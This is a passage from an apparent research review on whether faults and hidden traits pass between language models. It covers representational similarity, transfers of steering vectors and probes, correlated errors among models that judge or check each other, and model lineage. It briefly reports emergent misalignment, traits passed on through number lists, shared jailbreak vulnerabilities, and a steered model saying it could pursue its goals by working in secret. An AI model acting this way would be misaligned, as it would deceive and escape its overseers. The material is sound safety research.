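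The evidence from language models is much weaker. Pogoncheff and Beyeler used GPT-2 Small to teach larger GPT-2 models to answer questions, with and without a CKA term added to the soft labels. For GPT-2 Medium on science questions, adding CKA raised the share of the gap closed from 0% to 27.8% with one random seed and lowered it from 33.3% to 0% with another. The experiment also tests skill rather than disposition. The conference version adds a more relevant result, that language models became safer when the researchers combined the CKA loss with training on preferred and rejected answers.

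In a study of 20 open-weight models, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of harmless prompts tended to share vulnerabilities. It also reports that distillation on harmless data increased both the similarity and the sharing. But distillation changes many other things about a model, so the similarity itself may not be the cause.

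### How a bridge carries a direction

A bridge between language models is usually a linear map, fitted on ordinary text, that predicts one model's activations from the other's. It works like a stitching connector, but researchers can use it to move a single direction instead of joining two half-networks. If M is the map from model A to model B, then

B's activations ≈ M × (A's activations) + constant

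A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the map's constant term cancels and a vector v in A becomes Mv in B. A probe reads activations instead of changing them, so to use A's probe on B, researchers estimate A's activations from B's with a second map, N. This amounts to replacing the probe's weights w with Nᵀw.

For example, suppose model B represents a feature along the same direction as model A but twice as strongly. Transferring a steering vector from A to B then doubles its length, while transferring a probe halves its weight. A direction that works well for detecting a concept after transfer may therefore work poorly for changing behaviour.

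### Bridges within a family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together two sizes of model in each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families and measured how well the joined models predicted text. Their results provide some evidence on stitching in language models, which the older image studies could not. With Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model supplying the early layers and the 9-billion-parameter model the late ones, the loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the larger model alone. With the order reversed, it was 2.73, compared with 2.52 for the smaller model alone.

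The penalty depends on direction here too, but the larger model's early layers did not improve the smaller model, whereas wide image networks had improved narrow ones. The methods differ, however, because Chen and colleagues trained the connector to reproduce activations rather than to perform the task.

They then moved steering vectors between the two Gemma models to make one model answer in a language the prompt had not asked for. The transferred vector worked about as well as the model's own for some languages but hardly worked for others, and it tended to work better for more common languages. A single similarity score for the two models could not have predicted these differences, because the pair was the same for every language. The researchers used SVCCA, a relative of CKA, to choose which layers to join, but they did not test whether a higher score meant better steering.

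Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, moved vectors from the same smaller Gemma model to the larger one and tested something closer to a trait, including whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better by working in secret. On most tasks, the transferred vectors shifted the larger model's answers much as its own vectors did. Bello and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data, with the same tokens, learn parts of one common set of features. Their results fit that idea, but one pair of related models cannot show how transfer changes as similarity falls.

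### Bridges between families

A small experiment in 2026 compared five pairs of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using a version of CKA that corrects an upward bias in the ordinary score. The four pairs from different families scored only 0.18 to 0.22, even at their best-matching layers. The fifth pair, two sizes of Llama, scored 0.91.

The experimenter then fitted bridges for two of the pairs and moved probes across them. A probe that detects articles about sport was 97% accurate after moving between the two Llamas and 71% accurate after moving between Gemma and Qwen. A probe for toxic text was 74% and 64% accurate, respectively. A sentiment probe did no better than chance between Gemma and Qwen. CKA ranked the two pairs in the right order, but this was the only comparison available with two bridges, and the same order could be guessed from the models' names.

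Transfer can work much better between larger models from different families. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) built bridges between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It tested truthfulness and sentiment in all six source-to-target pairings, for 12 comparisons. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. A transferred steering vector kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and in 11 of the 12 comparisons it kept less than the probe did.

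Part of that gap comes from the scale, since the models' own probes were nearly perfect and the probe figures bunch together near 100%. On a scale that corrects for this, probes still did better in nine of the 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers set in advance, so this is a tendency rather than a firm rule. It suggests a problem for predicting trait transfer, which depends on changes in behaviour. Two models can be quite similar in how a concept is read from them but less similar in how it can be used to change their behaviour.

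Sadeghi and Becker also found that a bridge explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the receiving model's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A similarity score calculated on everyday text could therefore overstate how well two models' representations of a trait match.

### Whether the trait itself crossed

A change in behaviour after the crossing does not prove that the trait's direction caused it. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained models from four families on insecure code. The trained models put code into answers to questions unrelated to programming. For each model, Syed computed a direction as the average difference in activations between the trained and original versions. Subtracting this direction reduced the number of answers with unwanted code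 by 21 to 51 out of 115.

Syed then mapped each model's direction into the other three. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the unwanted code, by 13 to 46 answers. But in all six, a random direction of the same length, or one at right angles to the mapped direction, had a comparable effect. Within a single model, these control directions had very little effect in three of the four families. The mapped directions may have been so long that adding any direction of that length disrupted the model. Syed also fitted the maps on only 115 prompts, far fewer than the 12,800 texts that Sadeghi and Becker used.

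Almost any disruption can stop a model from writing unwanted code. Sadeghi and Becker instead measured movement towards a particular answer, which a random disruption is unlikely to produce consistently. Their evidence of transfer between models is therefore stronger, although they studied general concepts rather than a fault that training had introduced.

Transfer in Syed's experiments was also asymmetric. Gemma's direction reduced the unwanted code in all three other models, but none of their directions worked in Gemma. CKA gives a pair of models the same score in either order, so it could not predict this. However, random directions also worked, so the pattern may show which models are easy to disrupt rather than which ones share a trait.

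In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of CKA as a guide to building bridges. They built bridges for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and moved a probe that detects when a model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly. In one condition, they used CKA to decide how much each layer of one model should contribute to each layer of the other. In another, they matched layers by relative depth instead, so a layer halfway through one model went with a layer halfway through the other.

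The probe scored 0.55 to 0.60 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when the bridge matched layers by CKA, 0.65 to 0.66 when it matched them by relative depth, and 0.66 to 0.69 when it learned its own matching. CKA also made the bridges worse. The mapped activation closest to a model's real activation came from the right prompt about half the time with CKA, and 86% to 92% of the time with relative depth.

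Sudakov and colleagues turned the CKA scores into weights, but a rule that needs no measurement did better than these weights. The fault may lie partly in how they used the scores, since the weights may have blended too many layers together. They also tested how well CKA matches layers within a pair of models, not whether it can identify the pairs in which a probe will transfer.

### Access that ordinary distillation does not give

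*BIRD* gives some causal support to Chauhan and Shah's idea that a student needs aligned representations to use what its teacher knows. Making a student's representations more like a robust teacher's made the student more robust, even though the two had no common ancestor. But the researchers chose a visible behaviour, picked teachers that had it and used their hidden activations throughout. The bridges also need activations from both models, whereas a student that trains on number lists gets only the numbers.

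Researchers could test whether representational similarity causes trait transfer by changing similarity before attempting the transfer. They could train one Llama student to match the representations of a Qwen model with no special preference for cats, and train a second Llama student for just as long to match an unrelated model. Both students would then train on number lists generated by a Qwen teacher that prefers cats. If the first student picked up more of the preference, similarity would have a causal role in subliminal learning. If both stayed as resistant as Llama students usually are, matching the overall geometry would not be enough, and researchers would have to study the narrower links between the numbers and the trait.

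## Do related models make the same mistakes?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the teacher and the student. For the models that people use, developers rarely disclose the full ancestry, and outsiders can't rerun the training. Researchers can still give many models the same questions and check whether the models make the same mistakes. If ancestry shapes a model's faults, related models should share more mistakes than unrelated ones. On average they do, but the difference is often small, and capable models from different companies also share many mistakes.

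### Measuring correlated errors

Two models have *correlated errors* if they fail on the same items more often than their separate error rates imply. Suppose the models fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of the items, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Then

share on which both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study models that check one another. If two models each fail on 10% of items and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items. If the correlation is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 4.5%, so both fail on 5.5%. The second model then shares 55% of the first model's mistakes instead of 10%, which makes it a much worse checker.

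Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. A panel of n models with an average correlation of ρ provides about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

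Accurate models agree mostly because they are both right, so their raw agreement rate is a misleading measure of shared mistakes. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. With 50% accuracy, they match on only 50%. Researchers therefore have to subtract the agreement expected from the models' accuracies alone.

On multiple-choice questions, researchers can also check whether two models that both answer incorrectly choose the same wrong option. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two independent models will agree a third of the time if their wrong answers are spread evenly across them. But some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, independent models will agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time. Agreement well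 above a third therefore doesn't prove that two models have anything in common.

### Surveys of hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two leaderboards. The first, run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The second, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models, many of them proprietary, and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. If wrong answers had been spread evenly across the incorrect options, the rates would have been 13% and 33%. The Hugging Face rate is lower mainly because most of its questions have ten options.

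The researchers then used a regression to estimate which features of a pair of models are associated with higher agreement. The last row of the table is the sum of their separate estimates for accuracy.

| Feature of the pair | Added agreement on Hugging Face | Added agreement on HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Same architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

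On Hugging Face, agreement also fell by about 2 points for each standard deviation of difference in model size. Together, the features explained 34% of the variation in agreement on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

Lineage appears to matter more on Hugging Face, and accuracy more on HELM. Many of the Hugging Face models are fine-tunes of somebody else's base model, so two models with the same architecture probably often share a checkpoint. Even there, high accuracy can make up for a lack of shared lineage. According to the regression, two models from different companies with different architectures would agree about 54% of the time if both were two standard deviations above average in accuracy. Two models of average accuracy from the same company with the same architecture would agree equally often.

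In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves and compared the models' ratings with their own. More accurate models again made more similar errors, but coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement with a score called CAPA, which uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

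CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement assumes that the models are independent and spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. Chance agreement is then 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A score of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 is the maximum.

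Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. A shared developer can't explain the rise, because they compared only models from different developers. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Developers often use similar data and methods for that training, which might make their models more alike, but the study did not identify a cause.

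The same researchers found that models favour similar models when grading answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Across nine judges, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy.

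Another test measured CAPA before training, for 12 pairs of a weak teacher and a stronger student on 15 language tasks, to see whether it predicted how much the student would learn from the teacher's labels. Students improved more when they were *less* similar to their teacher, with a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This is the opposite of what happens with number lists, where traits transfer best between closely related models. A student can gain skill from a teacher that knows different things, so a good pairing for transferring skills may be a bad one for transferring hidden traits.

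### Same-family and cross-family pairs in 2026

Newer studies have compared error correlations within and between model families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked six leading proprietary models which of two responses was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for products in online shops. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models from five families, using probes on each model's activations to detect whether it treats a claim as true.

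| Study | Task | Correlation within families | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixture of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better response | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE* | Checking product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging claims, read by a probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |

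Family matters most in *SynthAVE*, perhaps because some of its same-family pairs are the same model with different prompts. But in every row, most of the correlation remains when the models come from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates, and errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family.

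Hossain and colleagues found the highest error correlation among models from three different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on a benchmark of preference pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Five smaller open-weight models were about 66% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.20.

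Choosing a checker from another family may therefore help less than people expect. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models across families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. This was partly because two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. With those models excluded, cross-family pairing still lowered the share by about one percentage point with the first probe, but did not lower it with the second.

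The formula for joint failure shows why pairing models from different families helps only a little. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Replacing one model with an equally accurate one from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Replacing it instead with a model from the same family that accepts only 15% of false claims helps about as much, lowering it to 8.1%.

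### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models can fail on the same questions just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 80% of questions and each has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the rest. Each model fails on 10% of all questions, and both fail on 5%, so their errors have a correlation of 0.44. This can happen even if neither model has influenced the other and they have no training data in common.

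Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data from both leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. They then measured how much models agreed beyond what ability and difficulty predicted. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

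However, the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample shares a misconception, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation between them. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies, some of which could answer the questions that had looked hard. They also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain any pattern of agreement. The amount of excess agreement therefore has no single correct value, because it depends on which differences between questions the analysis allows for and which models it includes.

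Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why similarity rises with capability. Their result doesn't rule out difficulty, because mixing easy and hard questions can raise the overall correlation even if similarity is the same for both kinds.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and the average correlation between the leading models' errors hardly changed (0.465 before and 0.467 after). But they measured difficulty by how well the weaker, open-weight models did. The two groups mostly struggled with different items (their errors had a correlation of only 0.07), so the adjustment could not have removed much of the correlation between the leading models' errors.

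Wrong answer keys could also explain shared mistakes, and they affect accurate models most. Suppose a benchmark asks which of two responses is better, and 4% of its labels are wrong. Two strong models each choose the better response 96% of the time, and their real mistakes are independent. The benchmark marks both of them wrong on most of the mislabelled items, so their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.46. For two weak models that choose correctly 66% of the time, the same faulty labels produce a correlation of only 0.02.

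In this example, the strong models would have a measured accuracy of 92% and the weak ones 65%, close to the accuracies of the two groups in the study by Hossain and colleagues. A small share of bad labels could therefore explain much of the gap between the groups, although nobody has shown that 4% of the study's labels are wrong. The correlations would look the same if the labels were right and the strong models gave the same wrong answers on those items, so people would have to recheck the items to find out which is true.

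Some researchers have rechecked benchmark answer keys. In *Stands to Reason* (2025), a study of how well models recognise idioms, human annotators reviewed answers that the benchmark had marked wrong and judged many of those from larger models to be valid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that newer benchmarks contain faults copied from the answer key of MMLU-Pro, which Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both used.

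However, agreement between models doesn't prove that a label is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions, out of 1,500 about images, on which all the usable answers from three models matched each other but not the answer key. It treats these only as candidates for review, because when two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the questions lowered this to 26% or 27%. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three suspicious questions. One probably had a wrong label, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice.

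Some failures are too widespread for model family to explain. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.3%. Those 17 problems may be very hard or have faulty answer keys, or the models may share a misconception.

Real events settle forecasting questions, so there is no answer key to cause problems, but a surprising event still makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. If three models each give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, all three are wrong by 60 points, whatever their reasons. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. Human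 forecasters face surprises too, so this comparison is more informative than the 0.77 alone, but the humans answered different questions.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Models can also give similar responses to requests that have no wrong answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to requests such as writing a metaphor about time. It describes the metaphors as falling into two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. The 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight different models on average.

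*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes much of this. Its reanalysis found one dominant metaphor and a long tail of less common ones, rather than two clusters. It also criticises the original study for comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which would be less alike anyway. Of the pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% passed the original study's threshold for near-identical content. Changing the prompt also made the responses more varied. The reanalysis leaves open whether models are unusually uniform.

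Even if the models are related, "time is a river" is a common English metaphor that a model could learn from almost any large collection of text. Its popularity among models is better evidence of similar training data than of a common ancestor.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes. They compared responses using a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If C is a text's compressed length, the distance between responses x and y is

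distance = (C(x and y together) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (larger of C(x) and C(y))

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. The researchers then removed the part of the distance they could predict from scrambled versions of the responses, which left differences in how the models order and structure their text.

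One study used 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts to predict which pairs would choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. It estimated each pair's chance agreement from the other 36 models, to account for wrong options that many models choose. Models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was −0.22, so the measure is a weak predictor. Still, five-model panels chosen with it gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable panels.

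The score requires only text, so it works for proprietary models. Related models probably write alike, so some of the score's success may come from shared ancestry. The result links similarity to shared faults but doesn't show that one causes the other. The same is true of the earlier finding that models with similar representations tend to share vulnerabilities.

### Tests of shared data and shared base models

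Researchers were studying uniform failures before chatbots became common. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that if many employers or lenders rely on one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one of them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems built from the same components fail the same people. Their measure is

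homogenization = (share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if failures were independent)

For two systems that each fail 10% of people and together fail 5.5%, the score is 5.5%/1% = 5.5.

Researchers tested the effect of shared data by training classifiers to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether someone in a US census survey had a job or health insurance. The classifiers either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a separate sample of the same size. Accuracy was nearly identical in the two conditions, but classifiers that shared a sample usually made mistakes about the same people more often. This is good evidence that shared data can cause correlated errors, because only the training data differed between the conditions. However, the classifiers were small, and in some settings sharing data had no effect or made overlapping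 mistakes less common.

The results for shared base models were mixed. The researchers built classifiers to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They adapted some from CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, and trained others from scratch. Contrary to their prediction, the classifiers trained from scratch had the most uniform failures. The researchers suggest that these classifiers picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's broader training made the others less prone to this. If so, the shared data had more effect than the shared base model.

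The way the researchers adapted the base model also affected how uniform the failures were. With both CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, failures were more uniform when they froze the base model and trained only a linear classifier on top than when they fine-tuned all the weights. But another method, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged, gave about the same uniformity as full fine-tuning. The share of weights that two models have in common therefore poorly predicts how often they fail together.

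Kim and colleagues later simulated a job market with language models. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake. The share rose somewhat when all the firms used models from one company, but it rose much more when they all used the same model.

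Few studies have yet compared models with known ancestry. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Sharing a checkpoint and training therefore seems to increase shared mistakes, but most of the two judges' errors still varied independently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), failures were no more correlated between models that shared only an initialization or only a data order than between models that shared neither.

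### Whether a model inherited its mistakes

Company and architecture are only rough guides to ancestry, because one company can pretrain two models separately and different companies can fine-tune the same open checkpoint. They also don't show when one model was trained on another's outputs, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was on R1's. Missing these links makes ancestry look less important than it is. But models from one company often share data and training methods as well as ancestors, which makes ancestry look more important than it is. The regression by Kim and colleagues can't separate these effects.

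Occasionally a match is so close that it suggests an undisclosed connection. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 were both wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related. Hard questions and faulty labels can't easily explain the match, because the average pair on the leaderboard agreed only 60% of the time. But we can't tell from the answers whether the two models share weights or training data, or whether the match came from how the leaderboard collected its results.

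Even when one model is known to have learned from another, they may share a mistake for some other reason. If both give the wrong date for a treaty, the student may have learned it from the teacher, or both may have learned it from the same website. Researchers can check this in transfer experiments by using control students, but surveys of finished models have no such control. These surveys can also miss traits that did transfer, since a student that has picked up a preference for cats from number lists may still get the same exam questions right and wrong as before.

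## How faults descend through a population of models

Two models can share a fault because one descends from the other, because they have a common ancestor, or because their developers trained them on the same text. A fault spreads through weights when developers fine-tune or merge existing models, and through text when they train a model on another model's outputs or on a corpus that contains model-written pages. CKA, stitching and mode connectivity detect descent through weights much better than descent through text.

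### Descent through weights

A developer who fine-tunes a checkpoint starts with a copy of all its weights, so the new model has every fault of the old one until training changes it. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, changes a model even less. Parent and child normally have a CKA near 1 and no barrier between them, so both measures would show that the models are related. But the scores would be about the same whether or not fine-tuning had removed a particular fault.

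Developers also merge models by averaging their weights. Suppose two models come from a checkpoint with weights W, and fine-tuning changed those weights by D in one and E in the other. The merged model has the weights

W + D/2 + E/2

Averaging two models fine-tuned from the same base keeps the base weights, W, intact but halves the change, D, that each parent acquired in fine-tuning. Merging should therefore weaken a fault that only one parent picked up in fine-tuning, but not one inherited from the base, though the faulty behaviour may not shrink in proportion to the weights. A merged model stays close to both parents, so similarity measures would also detect inheritance through merging.

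Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that merging is considerably rarer on Hugging Face than other ways of deriving a model. They suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on the site could end up in a single family.

### Descent through text

A student that trains on another model's outputs inherits behaviour but not weights. If the two have different base models, CKA between them may be low and a barrier between their weights impossible to measure, so neither comparison would reveal the connection. But teacher and student often share a base model, which is when hidden traits transfer best. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that developers refine models on their own outputs, and that some fine-tune an open pretrained model on text from its instruction-tuned version.

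A model can even influence another without writing anything. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) made eight almost identical versions of each of 8,000 photographs by slightly changing the cropping, colour and compression. For each photograph, models that preferred owls chose the version that made a human-written caption most likely. The researchers then trained student models on the chosen pictures and their captions.

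When asked to pick one of eight animals, Qwen3-VL students named the owl in 39.1% of their answers, compared with 28.6% for students trained on a neutral model's choices. The difference was 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points in three other models. None of the four combinations in which the student had a different base model from the teacher met the study's criterion for transfer.

Faults are hardest to trace when they spread through shared training data. If many developers train on the same model-written web pages, their models could all learn the same fault, even without sharing weights with the model that wrote the pages. This training might also make the new models more similar to one another, but developers can't tell from a similarity score which pages were responsible.

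### How concentrated ancestry is

Developers who upload a model to Hugging Face can record which model they started from. Laufer and colleagues used these records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen came directly from it, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

Some family trees are nearly 40 generations deep, but most are much wider than deep. The paper's counts imply that only about 21% of recorded fine-tunes (40,922 of 191,072) started from another fine-tune. Most fine-tunes are therefore one step from their base model, so a fault in a popular base model can reach thousands of others without persisting through many rounds of fine-tuning.

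Most new derivatives start from a few model families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked models derived from about 1,500 prominent open language models, excluding derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people had only repackaged to run on their own computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share built on Meta's models, mainly Llama, peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%. At Qwen's 69% share, two randomly chosen new derivatives would both descend from Qwen about 48% of the time (0.69²).

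Published counts of Qwen descendants differ. Hugging Face counted 151,448 over the summer of 2026, in a report that Constellation Research quotes. By the end of November the figure was above 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). But Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gives more than 300,000 for August, about twice Hugging Face's summer count.

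Even 170,000 is only about 6% of the more than 3 million public models on Hugging Face. That share makes Qwen look less dominant than the 69% does, but most of those models are hardly used. Another Chinese outlet, 华尔街见闻, reports in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that 85.6% of the site's models have had fewer than 200 downloads each, and that 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads.

Qwen models also don't all descend from the same checkpoint. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, and Laufer and colleagues count different sizes of Qwen1.5 as separate families because developers release each size as its own base model. Blank and colleagues found no transfer through number lists between different sizes of Qwen2.5. A fault that arose by chance in one checkpoint would therefore reach far fewer models than the 69% suggests, but a fault in training data that Alibaba used for every size could reach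 them all.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads on Hugging Face became much less concentrated, especially from early 2024, as more organisations and individual users published models. But many developers can build on the same model, so downloads can spread across more developers even as more models share an ancestor. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models. The developer's country is therefore an unreliable guide to a model's lineage.

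### Tests for undeclared descent

All these family trees rely on what developers choose to record, and documentation gets shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description page is about twice as long as its child's. Several groups have therefore designed tests that infer descent from the models themselves. Such a test can link unrelated models or miss a real relationship, and most of the evidence concerns the first error.

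*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that compare two models' weights and activations. To check for false positives, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and corpus but different initial weights and data order, then tested the pair at four points in training. The p-values (the probability of a match at least this close between independent models) were spread widely, as expected for unrelated models. If the test is valid, a 5% threshold wrongly links about 5% of independent pairs. CKA might well be high for two models this similar, so it could not distinguish common descent from common training data in the same way.

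For a developer who can only query a suspect model, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests of whether someone trained that model independently of the developer's own, and whether a given text came from the developer's model. The tests are exact, so the developer can set the false-alarm rate in advance. But they require the order of the original model's training data, which few companies publish, and either a lot of text from the suspect model or a set of retrained models for comparison.

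*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) infers how models are related without training records, which makes it useful for proprietary models. It compares models' outputs, converts the similarities into distances and draws a family tree, much as biologists do with genes. Yax and colleagues judged that the trees captured known relationships satisfactorily for 111 open and 45 closed models, but that judgement doesn't measure how often the trees are wrong. Two models can also produce similar text without either descending from the other.

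PhyloLM's distances also did not predict shared faults when Tieman and Markou tested them on 30 models. The average correlation between distance and shared wrong answers was 0.017 (95% interval −0.040 to 0.073). They could run the method only on models in chat mode, so the result may understate how well PhyloLM works.

Reconstructing a whole family tree is harder than testing a pair of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) used five trees that the researchers made by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models. Each tree had seven or nine models and at most three generations below the root. Success on trees this small would be weak evidence of accuracy on Hugging Face, where families are far larger and developers sometimes merge models from different branches.

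### Established cases and allegations

Descent is best established when developers disclose it, as DeepSeek did for its R1-Distill-Qwen models. Such a disclosure does not establish that a model inherited a particular fault.

It is much harder to find a case where someone has traced a specific fault from a released base model through its public descendants. Experiments show that models can inherit faults this way. Researchers could use the family trees to look for such cases, testing a base model, its descendants and a set of unrelated models for the same fault.

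Researchers tracing a fault through related models would have to allow for popular fine-tuning methods. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of one parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. They compared the models' recorded details, such as licence and language, not their behaviour. But if behaviour follows the same pattern, siblings could share a fault that came from a common fine-tuning dataset.

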